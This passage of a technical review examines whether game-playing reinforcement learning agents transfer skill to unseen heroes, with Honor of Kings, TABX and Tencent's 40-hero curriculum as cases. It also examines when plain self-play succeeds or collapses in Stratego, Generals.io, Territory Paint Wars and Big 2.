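The comparison is limited because an imitator that learned from 1,000 games is much weaker than the agents that beat professionals, and it had no chance to learn by trial and error. The recorded model is also an imperfect baseline, since it may have played some heroes better than others. However, three more elaborate learning methods showed the same pattern in one-on-one games. They won 31% or 32% of games with the training heroes, 6% to 8% when their own heroes varied and 42% to 52% when the opponent's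 did.

Qu and colleagues also tested a change of opponent with no change of hero. They recorded the same model playing one-on-one against weaker and stronger opponents, trained agents on those games, and tested them against an opponent of equal strength. The imitator won 19% of its games, compared with 33% when it had learned from games against the equal opponent. For one of the other methods, the figures were 32% and 31%. That method won only 8% when its own heroes varied, so an agent can cope with an unfamiliar level of opponent and still play an unfamiliar hero badly.

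### Training on several heroes

The obvious remedy is to train on more matchups. Wei and colleagues trained a Diaochan agent against five opposing heroes: Diaochan, Buzhihuowu, Luna, Ganjiangmoye and Zhongkui. To help with changes in the hero the agent controls, they trained another agent to play each of those five against Diaochan. They then tested both agents across all 20 heroes.

They also tried distillation, which trains one network to imitate the outputs of others. They trained five separate agents, one per matchup, and distilled them into one. This can be easier than learning all five matchups at once by reinforcement learning, because each original agent has to learn only one matchup.

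Both methods improved on the agent trained only on the mirror match, and they did about equally well. Wei and colleagues report improvements in every test, but also note that the win rate for Peiqinhu and Shangguanwaner was always zero, which made the methods hard to compare there. Both methods won nearly 100% of games with Buzhihuowu.

But Buzhihuowu was one of the five training heroes, so that success shows only that the agent could learn several matchups. The 15 heroes outside training are the test of transfer. The improvement there suggests that practising against a variety of heroes teaches an agent something more general, but it was too small for at least two of them, and training had already covered a quarter of the 20 heroes.

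Qu and colleagues had mixed results when they trained on recordings with varied heroes. In three-on-three games, varying the heroes on the imitator's own side raised its win rate from 17% to 57%, but in one-on-one games the rate rose only from 6% to 8%. When the opposing heroes varied, the three-on-three win rate fell from 21% to 9%. This may be because the recorded model had lost about three-quarters of those games, so the imitator learned mostly from the losing side.

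### When only the attributes change

A new hero brings new skills as well as different attributes, such as health, speed and damage. A simulator called TABX separates the effect of attributes from that of skills by letting researchers vary the attributes of units that all work in much the same way. *TABX* (Lee, Oh and Lee, 2026) uses it to test how well teams of agents handle attributes they haven't trained with.

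Each unit in TABX has seven actions. It can move in four directions, turn left or right, and either attack or heal, depending on its type. The agents see the attributes of every unit in view as numbers. Transfer should be easier than in Honor of Kings, because the actions don't change meaning and the agent can see how strong or fast a new opponent is.

Lee and colleagues trained agents in battles with randomly varied attributes, and separately in battles with randomly varied terrain, such as swamps that slow units and lava that damages them. The opponents followed simple hand-written rules. The researchers then tested the agents in four battles with new attributes and three with new terrain.

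Most of the training methods did well on new terrain, but none reached an average win rate of 50% with new attributes, even though the agents had trained with a wide range of attributes. So a network won't necessarily handle a new hero just because its inputs are numbers in a familiar format.

Agents trained with varied health alone won much less often than those trained with varied speed or varied damage. Lee and colleagues note that health has a particularly large effect on how hard a battle is. Some of the losses may therefore have come from battles that were difficult for anyone, and the average win rate has no reference point like the one in *Hokoff*.

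Plain domain randomisation worked better here than several methods designed to improve on it. Those methods repeatedly return to settings where the agent seems to have the most left to learn. Lee and colleagues suggest that this works badly when many units each have many attributes, because the agent needs broad experience more than practice on a few difficult cases.

### Three stages to 40 heroes

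These experiments tested how far an agent's skill carries over between heroes, but Tencent's best-known agent for Honor of Kings avoided the problem by training on far more of them. *Towards Playing Full MOBA Games with Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Ye, Chen and colleagues, 2020) describes this five-on-five agent, which had a pool of 40 heroes. OpenAI had tried 25 in Dota 2 before going back to 17.

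With no hero appearing twice in a game, the number of lineup pairs is

$$\binom{40}{10}\times\binom{10}{5}=213{,}610{,}453{,}056\approx2.1\times10^{11}$$

The first factor is the number of ways to choose ten heroes for the game, and the second is the number of ways to split them into two teams. Their product is 43,586 times as large as it would be with 17 heroes.

OpenAI Five had trained on random lineups from its pool of heroes. Ye and colleagues argue that random lineups become too confusing with a large pool, because each hero keeps meeting new combinations of teammates and opponents while all of them are still learning. They used a curriculum instead, starting with easy tasks and moving on to harder ones.

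Ye and colleagues divided the 40 heroes into four groups of ten. Within each group, the same five heroes always played the other five. Athena, for example, always had Consort Yu, Wu Zetian, Zhang Fei and Cao Cao as teammates. The team used records of human games to choose lineups in which each side won about half the time, because the agents would learn little from games that one side nearly always won.

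A separate network, called a teacher, learned each group by self-play. Each teacher had 9 million parameters, compared with 17 million in the final network. The teachers' ratings levelled off after about 72 hours. By then each could play ten heroes well but had trained on only one of the 213 billion lineup pairs.

**Distillation.** The team then trained a single larger network, the student, to imitate all four teachers. Its loss, the quantity that training tries to make small, was

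$$L(\theta)=\sum_i\mathbb{E}_{\pi_\theta}\left[\sum_t\left(H\big(\pi_i(s_t),\pi_\theta(s_t)\big)+\sum_k\big(\hat V_i^k(s_t)-\hat V_\theta^k(s_t)\big)^2\right)\right]$$

Here $\pi_i$ is the policy of teacher $i$, $\pi_\theta$ is the student's policy and $s_t$ is the situation at step $t$. The first term inside the sum is the cross-entropy between the two policies:

$$H(p,q)=-\sum_a p(a)\log q(a)$$

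Cross-entropy is lowest when the student's probability for each action matches the teacher's. Suppose the teacher retreats 80% of the time and attacks 20% of the time in some situation. A student that chooses each action half the time has a cross-entropy of 0.69, one that retreats 95% of the time has 0.64, and one that matches the teacher exactly has 0.50.

The second term compares the student's and teacher's predictions of future reward. Each network makes five predictions, indexed by $k$, one each for gathering gold and experience, kills, damage, attacks on buildings, and winning. The student thus learns the teacher's estimates of how well the game is going, along with its choice of actions. Further reinforcement learning needs these predictions to determine whether an action turned out better than expected.

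During distillation, the student plays the games, and the teacher for that lineup provides the action it would have taken at each step. Because a new student makes mistakes that its teacher would not, it reaches bad situations and can learn to recover from them. If the teacher played, the student would see only the situations that good play leads to. After about two days, the student was nearly as good as its teachers.

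In the last stage, training returned to self-play, with lineups drawn at random from all 40 heroes. The student had already learned to use every hero's skills, so this stage could focus on adapting them to new teammates and opponents.

### How much the curriculum helped

To measure the benefit, Ye and colleagues also trained agents on random lineups from the start. Each training run used 320 graphics processors and 35,000 processor cores, and took the following number of hours:

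| Heroes | Method | Fixed lineups | Distillation | Random lineups | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | Random from the start | 0 | 0 | 192 | 192 |
| 20 | Three stages | 72 | 48 | 24 | 144 |
| 40 | Random from the start | 0 | 0 | More than 480 | More than 480 |
| 40 | Three stages | 144 | 48 | 144 | 336 |

The curriculum saved a quarter of the training time with 20 heroes, and it may have been necessary for training to work with 40. After 480 hours with 40 heroes, the agent trained only on random lineups was still 400 Elo points below the target level. On the usual Elo scale, a player 400 points behind wins about one game in eleven.

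The target was the rating of an agent that specialised in just ten heroes. Five came from one teacher's group and five from another's, so no teacher had played that lineup. To reach the target, an agent had to combine heroes that different teachers had learned to play, which makes this a fair test of whether skill carries over between lineups. However, testing ten heroes gives little evidence of how well the agent played the other 30.

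The comparison also removed the first two stages together, so it can't show whether the main benefit came from practising balanced lineups, learning ten heroes at a time or distillation itself. Besides the curriculum, Ye and colleagues made another improvement on OpenAI's approach. They found that the agent did better when, during training only, the part of the network that predicts reward received information about hidden enemies.

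The training times suggest that knowledge of a hero carries over well between lineups. Going from 20 to 40 heroes multiplied the number of lineup pairs by 4,588, but the last stage of training took only six times as long. An agent that had to learn each lineup separately would have needed far longer. OpenAI's early experiment with 80 heroes also suggested that this knowledge carries over, but Tencent trained its 40-hero agent to the level of professional players.

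### Results against professionals and the public

Between February and April 2020, the agent played 42 matches against professional teams and won 40 (95.2%). Given the number of matches, its true win rate against such teams could plausibly have been between 84% and 99%. The organisers encouraged the professionals to use their best heroes and try different strategies. An earlier version with 20 heroes had won all 30 of its matches against professionals.

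Tencent then put the agent into the public game for five days in May. Only players near High King, the top rank, could take part. They could play as often as they liked and earned a title and rewards if they won. The agent won 627,280 of 642,047 matches, or 97.7%.

This was a much bigger test against unfamiliar opponents than OpenAI Five Arena, with about 88 times as many games. The agent's lower win rate doesn't mean it was weaker than OpenAI Five, since the games differ and Tencent admitted only highly ranked players. People won 14,767 matches, but Ye and colleagues don't say how these wins were spread among teams. Neither this total nor the professionals' two wins can show whether anyone found a strategy that worked repeatedly, as one team did in Arena.

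Speed probably gave the agent less of an advantage than in some earlier matches. It responded in 193 milliseconds, which is fast for a person but not extremely so, and averaged 80.5 actions per minute, almost exactly the same as top players.

The agent's hero draft may have helped it more. With 40 heroes, searching every draft was no longer practical, so Ye and colleagues trained a network to estimate how promising a partial draft was and searched only the most useful continuations. In tests, this method averaged an 86% win rate against random picks and 68% against always picking the available hero with the highest win rate. If the agent also drafted this way against people, some of its wins came from choosing better heroes.

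The human players could choose only from the same 40 heroes, but there were no other restrictions on items or rules. The agent therefore never faced the game's other 61 heroes, even when professionals were free to pick their favourites from the 40. These 40 heroes made up about two-fifths of the roster but allowed only one in 23,000 of the lineup pairs possible in the full game.

### Wider coverage or transfer to new heroes?

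Tencent's five-on-five system shows that one agent can cover many heroes. It could play with and against all 40 heroes in its pool because it had practised with all of them, first in a fixed lineup and then in random ones. The 40 included Shangguan Wan'er, with whom the one-on-one Diaochan agent had won no games. Ye and colleagues report no test with a hero from outside the pool.

The agent did transfer what it knew to new lineups of familiar heroes. Two teams could easily choose a combination that had never come up in training, and the agent still had to play it well. But each hero's skills were unchanged, so each button still did what the network had learned. The results from *Hokoff* suggest that transfer is much harder when the buttons do unfamiliar things.

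The curriculum could nevertheless reduce the computation needed to add heroes. Tencent could train a new teacher on ten more heroes, distill it into the existing network along with the old teachers, and then return to random lineups. Ye and colleagues didn't report how long this would take, or whether the network would become worse at playing some of the first 40 heroes. In 2020 they were working on an agent for the complete roster. But a 2025 review by Li and colleagues still described Tencent's system as covering 40 heroes, and counted 113 in the full game.

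Tencent could separate coverage from transfer by leaving one hero out of training, measuring how the agent performs with and against that hero, and then recording how much practice it needs to catch up. The Melee researchers measured only the practice needed, and found that a network could learn a new character in about a fifth of the usual time. Nguyen and colleagues measured both the initial drop in performance and the recovery, but only against new scripted opponents.

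The most encouraging result on unseen characters comes from Naruto Mobile, another mobile fighting game. In *Advancing DRL Agents in Commercial Fighting Games*, Zhang, He and colleagues (2024) trained an agent called Shūkai in a league on only 13% of the game's characters. They report that it was consistently competent with all of them.

Shūkai's developers designed the game description it receives to work across characters. This may be why Shūkai did better than the one-hero Honor of Kings agents, though it had also trained on a wider selection of characters. Unlike the 40-hero agent, Shūkai serves as a practice partner for ordinary players, so it can be useful with a character long before it could beat a professional.

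## Smaller games where plain self-play held up or collapsed

OpenAI Five played a fifth of its training games against earlier versions of itself, and AlphaStar trained in a league with exploiters. Neither OpenAI nor DeepMind repeated its full training run without these extra opponents, so it's hard to say how much they mattered at that scale. Testing this takes less compute in smaller games, but the results from 2025 and 2026 are mixed. In the strategy game Generals.io, an agent that trained only against its current self came first on the public ladder. In a simpler game, Territory Paint Wars, an agent trained in a broadly similar way ended up losing most of its games to an opponent that moved at random.

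### The argument for a single well-tuned agent

Researchers long assumed that algorithms based on game theory would clearly beat general-purpose ones in games with hidden information, according to MIT's *In game theory, generalists sometimes win out over specialists*. Rudolph, Lichtlé and colleagues (2025) argue in *Reevaluating Policy Gradient Methods for Imperfect-Information Games* that this may be wrong. They hypothesize that, with proper tuning, policy gradient methods do at least as well as methods built on fictitious play and its relatives. Policy gradient methods, which include PPO, the algorithm behind OpenAI Five, shift a policy's probabilities towards actions that turned out well.

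Much of the tuning concerns regularisation, which here means discouraging the policy from becoming too predictable. An algorithm called magnetic mirror descent shows how this works. Its new policy is

$$\pi_{t+1}=\arg\max_{\pi}\;\mathbb{E}_{a\sim\pi}\,q(a)-\alpha\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi,\rho)-\frac1\eta\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi,\pi_t)$$

where $q(a)$ is the value of action $a$, $\rho$ is a fixed reference policy such as choosing at random, and KL measures how far apart two policies are. The number $\alpha$ sets how strongly the reference policy pulls on the new one, and $\eta$ sets how far one update can go. In a small game, the solution is

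$$\pi_{t+1}(a)\propto\left[\pi_t(a)\,\rho(a)^{\alpha\eta}\,e^{\eta q(a)}\right]^{1/(1+\alpha\eta)}$$

Suppose two rock-paper-scissors players both choose rock 50% of the time and paper and scissors 25% each, which has an exploitability of 0.25. Paper is worth 0.25 per round, rock 0 and scissors −0.25. With $\eta=1$ and no pull, one update takes both players to 49% rock, 32% paper and 19% scissors, and exploitability rises to 0.30. With $\alpha=1$ and a pull towards random play, they move to 41% rock, 33% paper and 26% scissors, and exploitability falls to 0.16. The players keep cycling without the pull but settle down with it, even though they only ever play each other's current policy.

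The pull towards random play also introduces an error. If rock's win over scissors counts double, the equilibrium is no longer to play each move a third of the time, and a permanent pull keeps the players away from it, so training has to weaken the pull over time. *A Policy-Gradient Approach to Solving Imperfect-Information Games with Best-Iterate Convergence* (Liu, Farina and Ozdaglar, 2024) proves that one policy gradient method approaches the equilibrium of the regularised game, which includes the pull, through self-play. The guarantee applies to the best policy reached during training, which may not be the last.

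Rudolph and colleagues tested their hypothesis on five games for which they could compute exploitability exactly. One was a version of Liar's Dice, and the others were versions of tic-tac-toe and Hex in which players can't see each other's moves. They compared three policy gradient methods with four alternatives, including NFSP, which is based on fictitious play, and PSRO, which builds a population by training each new member against an equilibrium mixture of the existing ones. For every pairing of game and algorithm, they tried 50 settings with three random seeds each, then ran the best five with ten new seeds each, for a total of 7,000 runs across all pairings.

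The policy gradient methods did best overall. NFSP matched or came close to them in a few cases, while PSRO mostly did badly. But each run lasted only 10 million steps, which puts population methods at a disadvantage because every new member needs its own round of reinforcement learning. Rudolph and colleagues also tested only the original versions of NFSP and PSRO, not a league with exploiters like AlphaStar's, and they acknowledge that four of their five games are rather alike. The experiment is good evidence that small games don't require a population, but it doesn't show whether StarCraft II does.

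### Stratego against an opponent who could study the agent

Stratego is a much larger test. Each player secretly arranges 40 pieces and tries to capture the opponent's flag, and a piece's rank stays hidden until it fights. DeepMind's agent DeepNash also learned by regularised self-play, and DeepMind (2022) announced that the agent had reached an all-time top-three ranking on the online platform Gravon. However, Sokota, Vinitsky and colleagues (2025) point out in *Scalable Decision Making for Games of Imperfect Information* that its opponents there were far below the top human level and didn't know they were playing a program. DeepNash won 19 games and lost 9 in a demonstration at the 2023 world championship.

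Sokota and colleagues built a stronger agent, Ataraxos, with a single policy gradient learner and no population. They began training with large updates and a strong pull towards random play, then gradually reduced both. When they weakened the pull too quickly, the agent improved fast at first, but its play became predictable and often easy to exploit, and it stopped learning.

Ataraxos then played 20 games over three weeks against Pim Niemeijer, a four-time world champion, winning 15, losing 1 and drawing 4. Niemeijer knew that the agent would not adapt to him and earned a bonus for every win or draw, so he could look for weaknesses and had a reason to. AtaraxosAI's *Ataraxos vs. Pim Niemeijer* reports that another former world champion considered this a large handicap for the agent. The StarCraft II agent ROA-Star roughly broke even in a similar test, so Ataraxos's result is much more convincing.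 It still doesn't measure exploitability, because 20 games give one person little time to search for weaknesses.

The agent also relied on search, which self-play can mislead. Before each move, Ataraxos estimates the opponent's hidden pieces and plays out possible continuations. It does both with networks trained on its own games, so the search models an opponent much like Ataraxos. Sokota and colleagues therefore keep the chosen move close to the trained policy. When they removed this restriction, the agent's Elo fell from 2,218 to 1,733, well below the 2,095 it reached without any search. The search had exploited habits of the agent's own network that other opponents don't share.

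Training Ataraxos cost less than $8,000, compared with an estimated $3 million to $4.5 million for DeepNash. A population of agents might have helped, but Ataraxos evidently didn't need one to beat the best human player.

### Generals.io: first place with no past opponents

Generals.io is closer to StarCraft II because both players move at the same time and have to balance expansion against defence. Each player starts with one cell, called the general, on a grid of up to 23 by 23 cells. The general produces a unit every other turn, and every 50 turns each cell a player owns gains one more. Players send units into neighbouring cells to take territory, and opposing armies cancel each other out one for one. A player wins by capturing the enemy general. Players can see only their own cells and those next to them, but a public scoreboard shows each player's total land and units.

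Straka, Lisý and Schmid (2026), in *Superhuman AI for Generals.io Using Self-Play Reinforcement Learning*, trained their agent from random weights for seven days on four GPUs. The current version of the network played both sides of every game. Its only reward was 1 for a win and −1 for a loss, even though games lasted about 730 turns on average. They used PPO with a small bonus for keeping the policy unpredictable.

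Random moves almost never capture a distant general, so an untrained agent would have had nothing to learn from. Training therefore began with the two generals two to six steps apart and increased the distance in five stages. The researchers also discarded the three-quarters of moves whose outcomes were closest to the agent's predictions, which halved the time each round of training took.

The version that played humans was an average of past weights:

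$$\bar\theta_t=0.999\,\bar\theta_{t-1}+0.001\,\theta_t$$

Here $\theta_t$ stands for the network's weights after iteration $t$, so $\bar\theta_t$ mostly reflects the last 1,000 iterations or so. This resembles fictitious play, but Brown's method averages what the players do, whereas this formula averages the weights. The result is a single new policy, and Robinson's proof doesn't apply to it.

Straka and colleagues suggest that the average may retain skills for playing against opponents that the current version no longer faces. In direct games at the end of training, it was 32 Elo points ahead of the latest version, which means winning about 55% of the time. But both came from the same training run, so these games don't show whether averaging helps against unfamiliar play.

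The agent then spent two months on the public one-on-one ladder with its weights fixed. It came first in all ten weekly standings that overlapped this period and won 946 of its 1,147 rated games, or 82.5%. It won 88% of its games against humans rated below 80 and 70% against those rated 100 or more. It beat the two highest-rated humans 189–67 and 32–18, including a few games played after the two months ended. Each turn lasts half a second for everyone, so fast reactions probably helped it less than they helped AlphaStar in its first matches.

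These results are better evidence about repeated play than AlphaStar's 30 anonymous games per race. Mithraaaa, whom the community regards as the best player ever, played 256 games against the same fixed agent and won 26%. No opponent with at least ten games on the ladder won half of them, though one won 9 of 21. Mithraaaa had plenty of chances to find a simple trick that reliably beat the agent, if one existed.

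Straka and colleagues report no attempt to train an adversary against the agent. A second agent won 98% of games against OpenAI Five, which had also looked almost unbeatable to the public. Replays of the ladder games are public, so others could at least look for a pattern in the 201 losses.

The researchers also didn't experiment with a population of opponents; they varied only the reward, the averaging, the discarding of moves and the schedules for weakening the unpredictability bonus and slowing down learning. Their new agent won 22 of 23 games against an earlier Generals.io agent by two of them, which had used human games, extra rewards and a population of three models. But the new agent also had a far faster simulator, so this result doesn't isolate the effect of dropping the population. Their work shows that past opponents weren't necessary for first place, but not whether they would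 have helped.

On the ladder, the agent faced new opponents and new maps. The maps have random mountains, neutral castles and starting positions, but they come from the same kind of generator as the training maps. Both players always have the same type of unit, so Generals.io has nothing like a new hero or race.

### How a Territory Paint Wars agent came to lose to random moves

In Singh (2026), *Territory Paint Wars*, two agents called Pink and Green move around a 10-by-10 grid and claim each cell they enter. An agent can also spend a step locking its current cell so that the opponent can't take it. Whoever owns more cells after 250 steps wins. The grid and starting positions never change. Pink and Green have separate networks that learn at the same time.

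The first version won only 26.8% of its games against an opponent that moved at random, because of mistakes such as rewarding the same locks again at every step. Once Singh fixed these mistakes, Pink won 73.5% of its games against the random opponent after 8,000 training games, but only 21.6% after 12,000. Over the same period, Pink's win rate against Green stayed near 50%.

Singh attributes the collapse to co-adaptation, in which each agent specialises in beating the other's current habits. For example, if Green always heads for the same area first, Pink can gain by learning to get there sooner. Green then changes its route, and Pink adjusts again. Neither agent gets much practice in situations that the other never creates, and training can gradually erase what it had learned about them. A random opponent creates many such situations, even if it plays badly.

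The usual training curve shows only how the two agents do against each other. Every win for Pink is a loss for Green, so the curve stays near 50% whether both improve or both get worse at the same rate. Detecting a decline requires an opponent that doesn't change, so Singh recommends regular tests against one.

Singh describes the outcome as a Nash equilibrium between two narrow policies, but it can't be an equilibrium of the game itself. The game is symmetric, so an equilibrium policy would at least break even against every opponent, including a random one. The agents may instead have been cycling through strategies, as rock-paper-scissors players do without regularisation, or have settled into habits that happened to work against the other agent.

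The fix was to replace Green with the random opponent in 20% of the training games. Over ten runs, Pink then won an average of 77.1% of its games against the random opponent, though individual runs ranged from 56% to 94%. A little practice against an outside opponent can therefore prevent the collapse. But because the random opponent was now part of training, the test no longer measured how Pink would cope with a new opponent. The fix resembles OpenAI's addition of the early magic wand to its one-on-one bot's list of item builds.

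The evidence for the collapse comes from a single run. Two other runs suggest that the choice of opponents wasn't the only problem. Both included the random opponent, but one used badly scaled inputs and the other used a cruder way of crediting early moves for later rewards. Their final win rates were 12.6% and 9.6%, even lower than without the random opponent. In the run with badly scaled inputs, Pink had beaten Green in nearly every training game, so a high win rate in training did not guarantee general skill.

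### Past versions as opponents in Big 2

Neither Singh nor Straka and colleagues compared the current agent with its own past versions as opponents. Patwa (2026), in *Self-Play Reinforcement Learning under Imperfect Information in Big 2*, did so in a card game where four players race to get rid of their cards. Each agent trained for 320,000 games. It played against its current self, its saved past versions or a hand-written program called Smart. Patwa then tested each PPO agent against three copies of the same scripted player, so a win rate of 25% would be average:

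| Training opponents | Against random players | Against Greedy | Against Smart |
|---|---|---|---|
| Current self | 90.1% | 64.8% | 43.5% |
| Past versions | 88.7% | 61.6% | 40.6% |
| Smart only | 83.9% | 55.4% | 37.8% |

The agent that trained only against Smart did worst even against Smart. Patwa suggests that a fixed opponent keeps leading the game into the same few situations, so the agent explores too little. Training against past versions may waste time on mistakes the agent has already learned to punish.

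The differences between training against current and past opponents are small, and each result comes from one training run and 1,000 test games. Patwa also didn't measure forgetting, which is the main reason to keep past versions. Regularisation made more difference in this game. A moderate bonus for unpredictable play raised the win rate against Smart from 37.1% to 43.5%, while a bonus twice as large raised it to 39.7%.

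### A ten-hero game with only one opponent

In *Learning in Dreams, Winning in Reality*, Kieto (October 2026) trained an agent without self-play on a small game in the same genre as Dota 2, with two teams of five heroes. The agent practised inside a simulation that another network had learned from recorded games. Its opponent in both the simulation and the real tests was always PufferNet, the agent that comes with the game.

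At first, the agent won none of its real games. Longer practice games and changes to the reward raised its win rate on the Radiant side to 33.7%. Kieto then kept retraining the simulation on the agent's newest real games, which raised the rate to 53.0%. Finally, Kieto removed the penalty for dying and tied the agent to the best policy found so far. The final agent won 70.2% of 600 games.

Before that last step, training repeatedly collapsed. The agent would rise to about 30 wins in 60 real games, then fall to eight or fewer within a few updates. It was learning to avoid fights because the simulation made avoiding them look better than it was. No measurement inside the simulation tracked the fall in real wins, and as in Territory Paint Wars, only games outside the training loop showed the problem.

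PufferNet won all 300 of its games as radiant against itself, compared with the trained agent's 70.2%, so the agent was still worse than PufferNet at using that side's advantage. Neither won any games as dire, the other side.

The results also don't show how the agent would do against opponents other than PufferNet. Kieto set aside random seeds for the final tests, which guards against picking a version that did well by luck, but a new seed doesn't change how PufferNet plays. The agent wins by spreading its heroes across the map and loses 3.3 of them for every enemy it kills. A team that took advantage of how spread out they are might beat it easily. The same five types of hero appeared on each side throughout, so the study doesn't test new heroes either.

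### Why a population might still be needed

The strongest evidence for training with populations comes from DeepMind's smaller StarCraft II runs, where playing against past opponents reduced forgetting and adding exploiters raised the main agents' ratings. A ladder record like the one in Generals.io could easily fail to show forgetting, because few people are likely to play like the agent's old versions.

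Regularisation towards random play keeps individual actions unpredictable, but it is unlikely to produce a long, coordinated plan such as a cannon rush. An exploiter can practise such a plan until it works.

AlphaStar trained with a population of agents and still lost to cannon rushes, so a population guarantees little in practice. Populations also split the training budget among their agents, which may explain why they did badly in the short runs by Rudolph and colleagues.

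### What could explain the different results

The four cases of plain self-play differ in several ways at once:

| Game | What varies between games, apart from play | Length of training | Result of plain self-play |
|---|---|---|---|
| Generals.io | Map and starting positions | About 40 billion turns | First on the ladder |
| Stratego | Both players' hidden setups | 208 billion steps | Beat a world champion 15–1 |
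| Hidden-move tic-tac-toe and Hex | Nothing | 10 million steps | Less exploitable than PSRO overall |
| Territory Paint Wars | Nothing | 3 million steps | Lost to random moves |

Too little training alone doesn't explain Pink's collapse. Scale is the most obvious difference, since the Generals.io agent trained for about 13,000 times as many turns as Pink. But more training made Pink worse, and the tic-tac-toe and Hex agents did well with only about three times as many steps as Pink.

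The size of each batch may matter more than the total. Singh updated each network after every game, making four passes over that game, so an update could easily fit the other agent's latest quirk. In Generals.io, each update cycle used about a million turns from 2,048 parallel games, and the highest learning rate was a third of Singh's. This fits Sokota and colleagues' argument that self-play fails when updates are too large for the amount of regularisation.

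The strength of regularisation is hard to compare. Singh gave Pink's unpredictability bonus a constant weight of 0.01, while the weight in Generals.io fell from 0.05 to about 0.006, so Pink's was nominally larger by the end. But Pink's rewards added up to between 5 and 30 per game, instead of 1 for a win, so a bonus with the same weight may have had much less influence.

Random maps probably helped in Generals.io. No fixed route works on every map, so the agent has to respond to what it sees, as with the domain randomisation in OpenAI's early bots. Pink could get by with a memorised route because its grid never changed. But policy gradients did well on tic-tac-toe and Hex, whose boards don't change either, so random maps can't be essential in every game, though they might make up for weaker regularisation.

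Another possibility is that Generals.io has few strategies that beat one another in a circle. Its players have one type of unit and no build orders, so most improvements in timing or defence may help against every opponent, unlike the choice of an army in StarCraft II. If this is the main difference, we can infer little about StarCraft II from the success of plain self-play in Generals.io. Straka and colleagues had 120 saved versions of their agents play one another for one experiment, so they could test this by counting the trios that beat one another in a circle, as DeepMind did for its league.

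Testing these explanations separately would take the least compute in Territory Paint Wars, where a full run takes about six hours on a personal computer at the speed Singh reports. Each set of runs could make only one change, using larger batches, a stronger bonus for unpredictability, random starting positions or past versions of the agent as opponents. The tests would need opponents that none of the agents had trained with, including an adversary trained against each finished agent.
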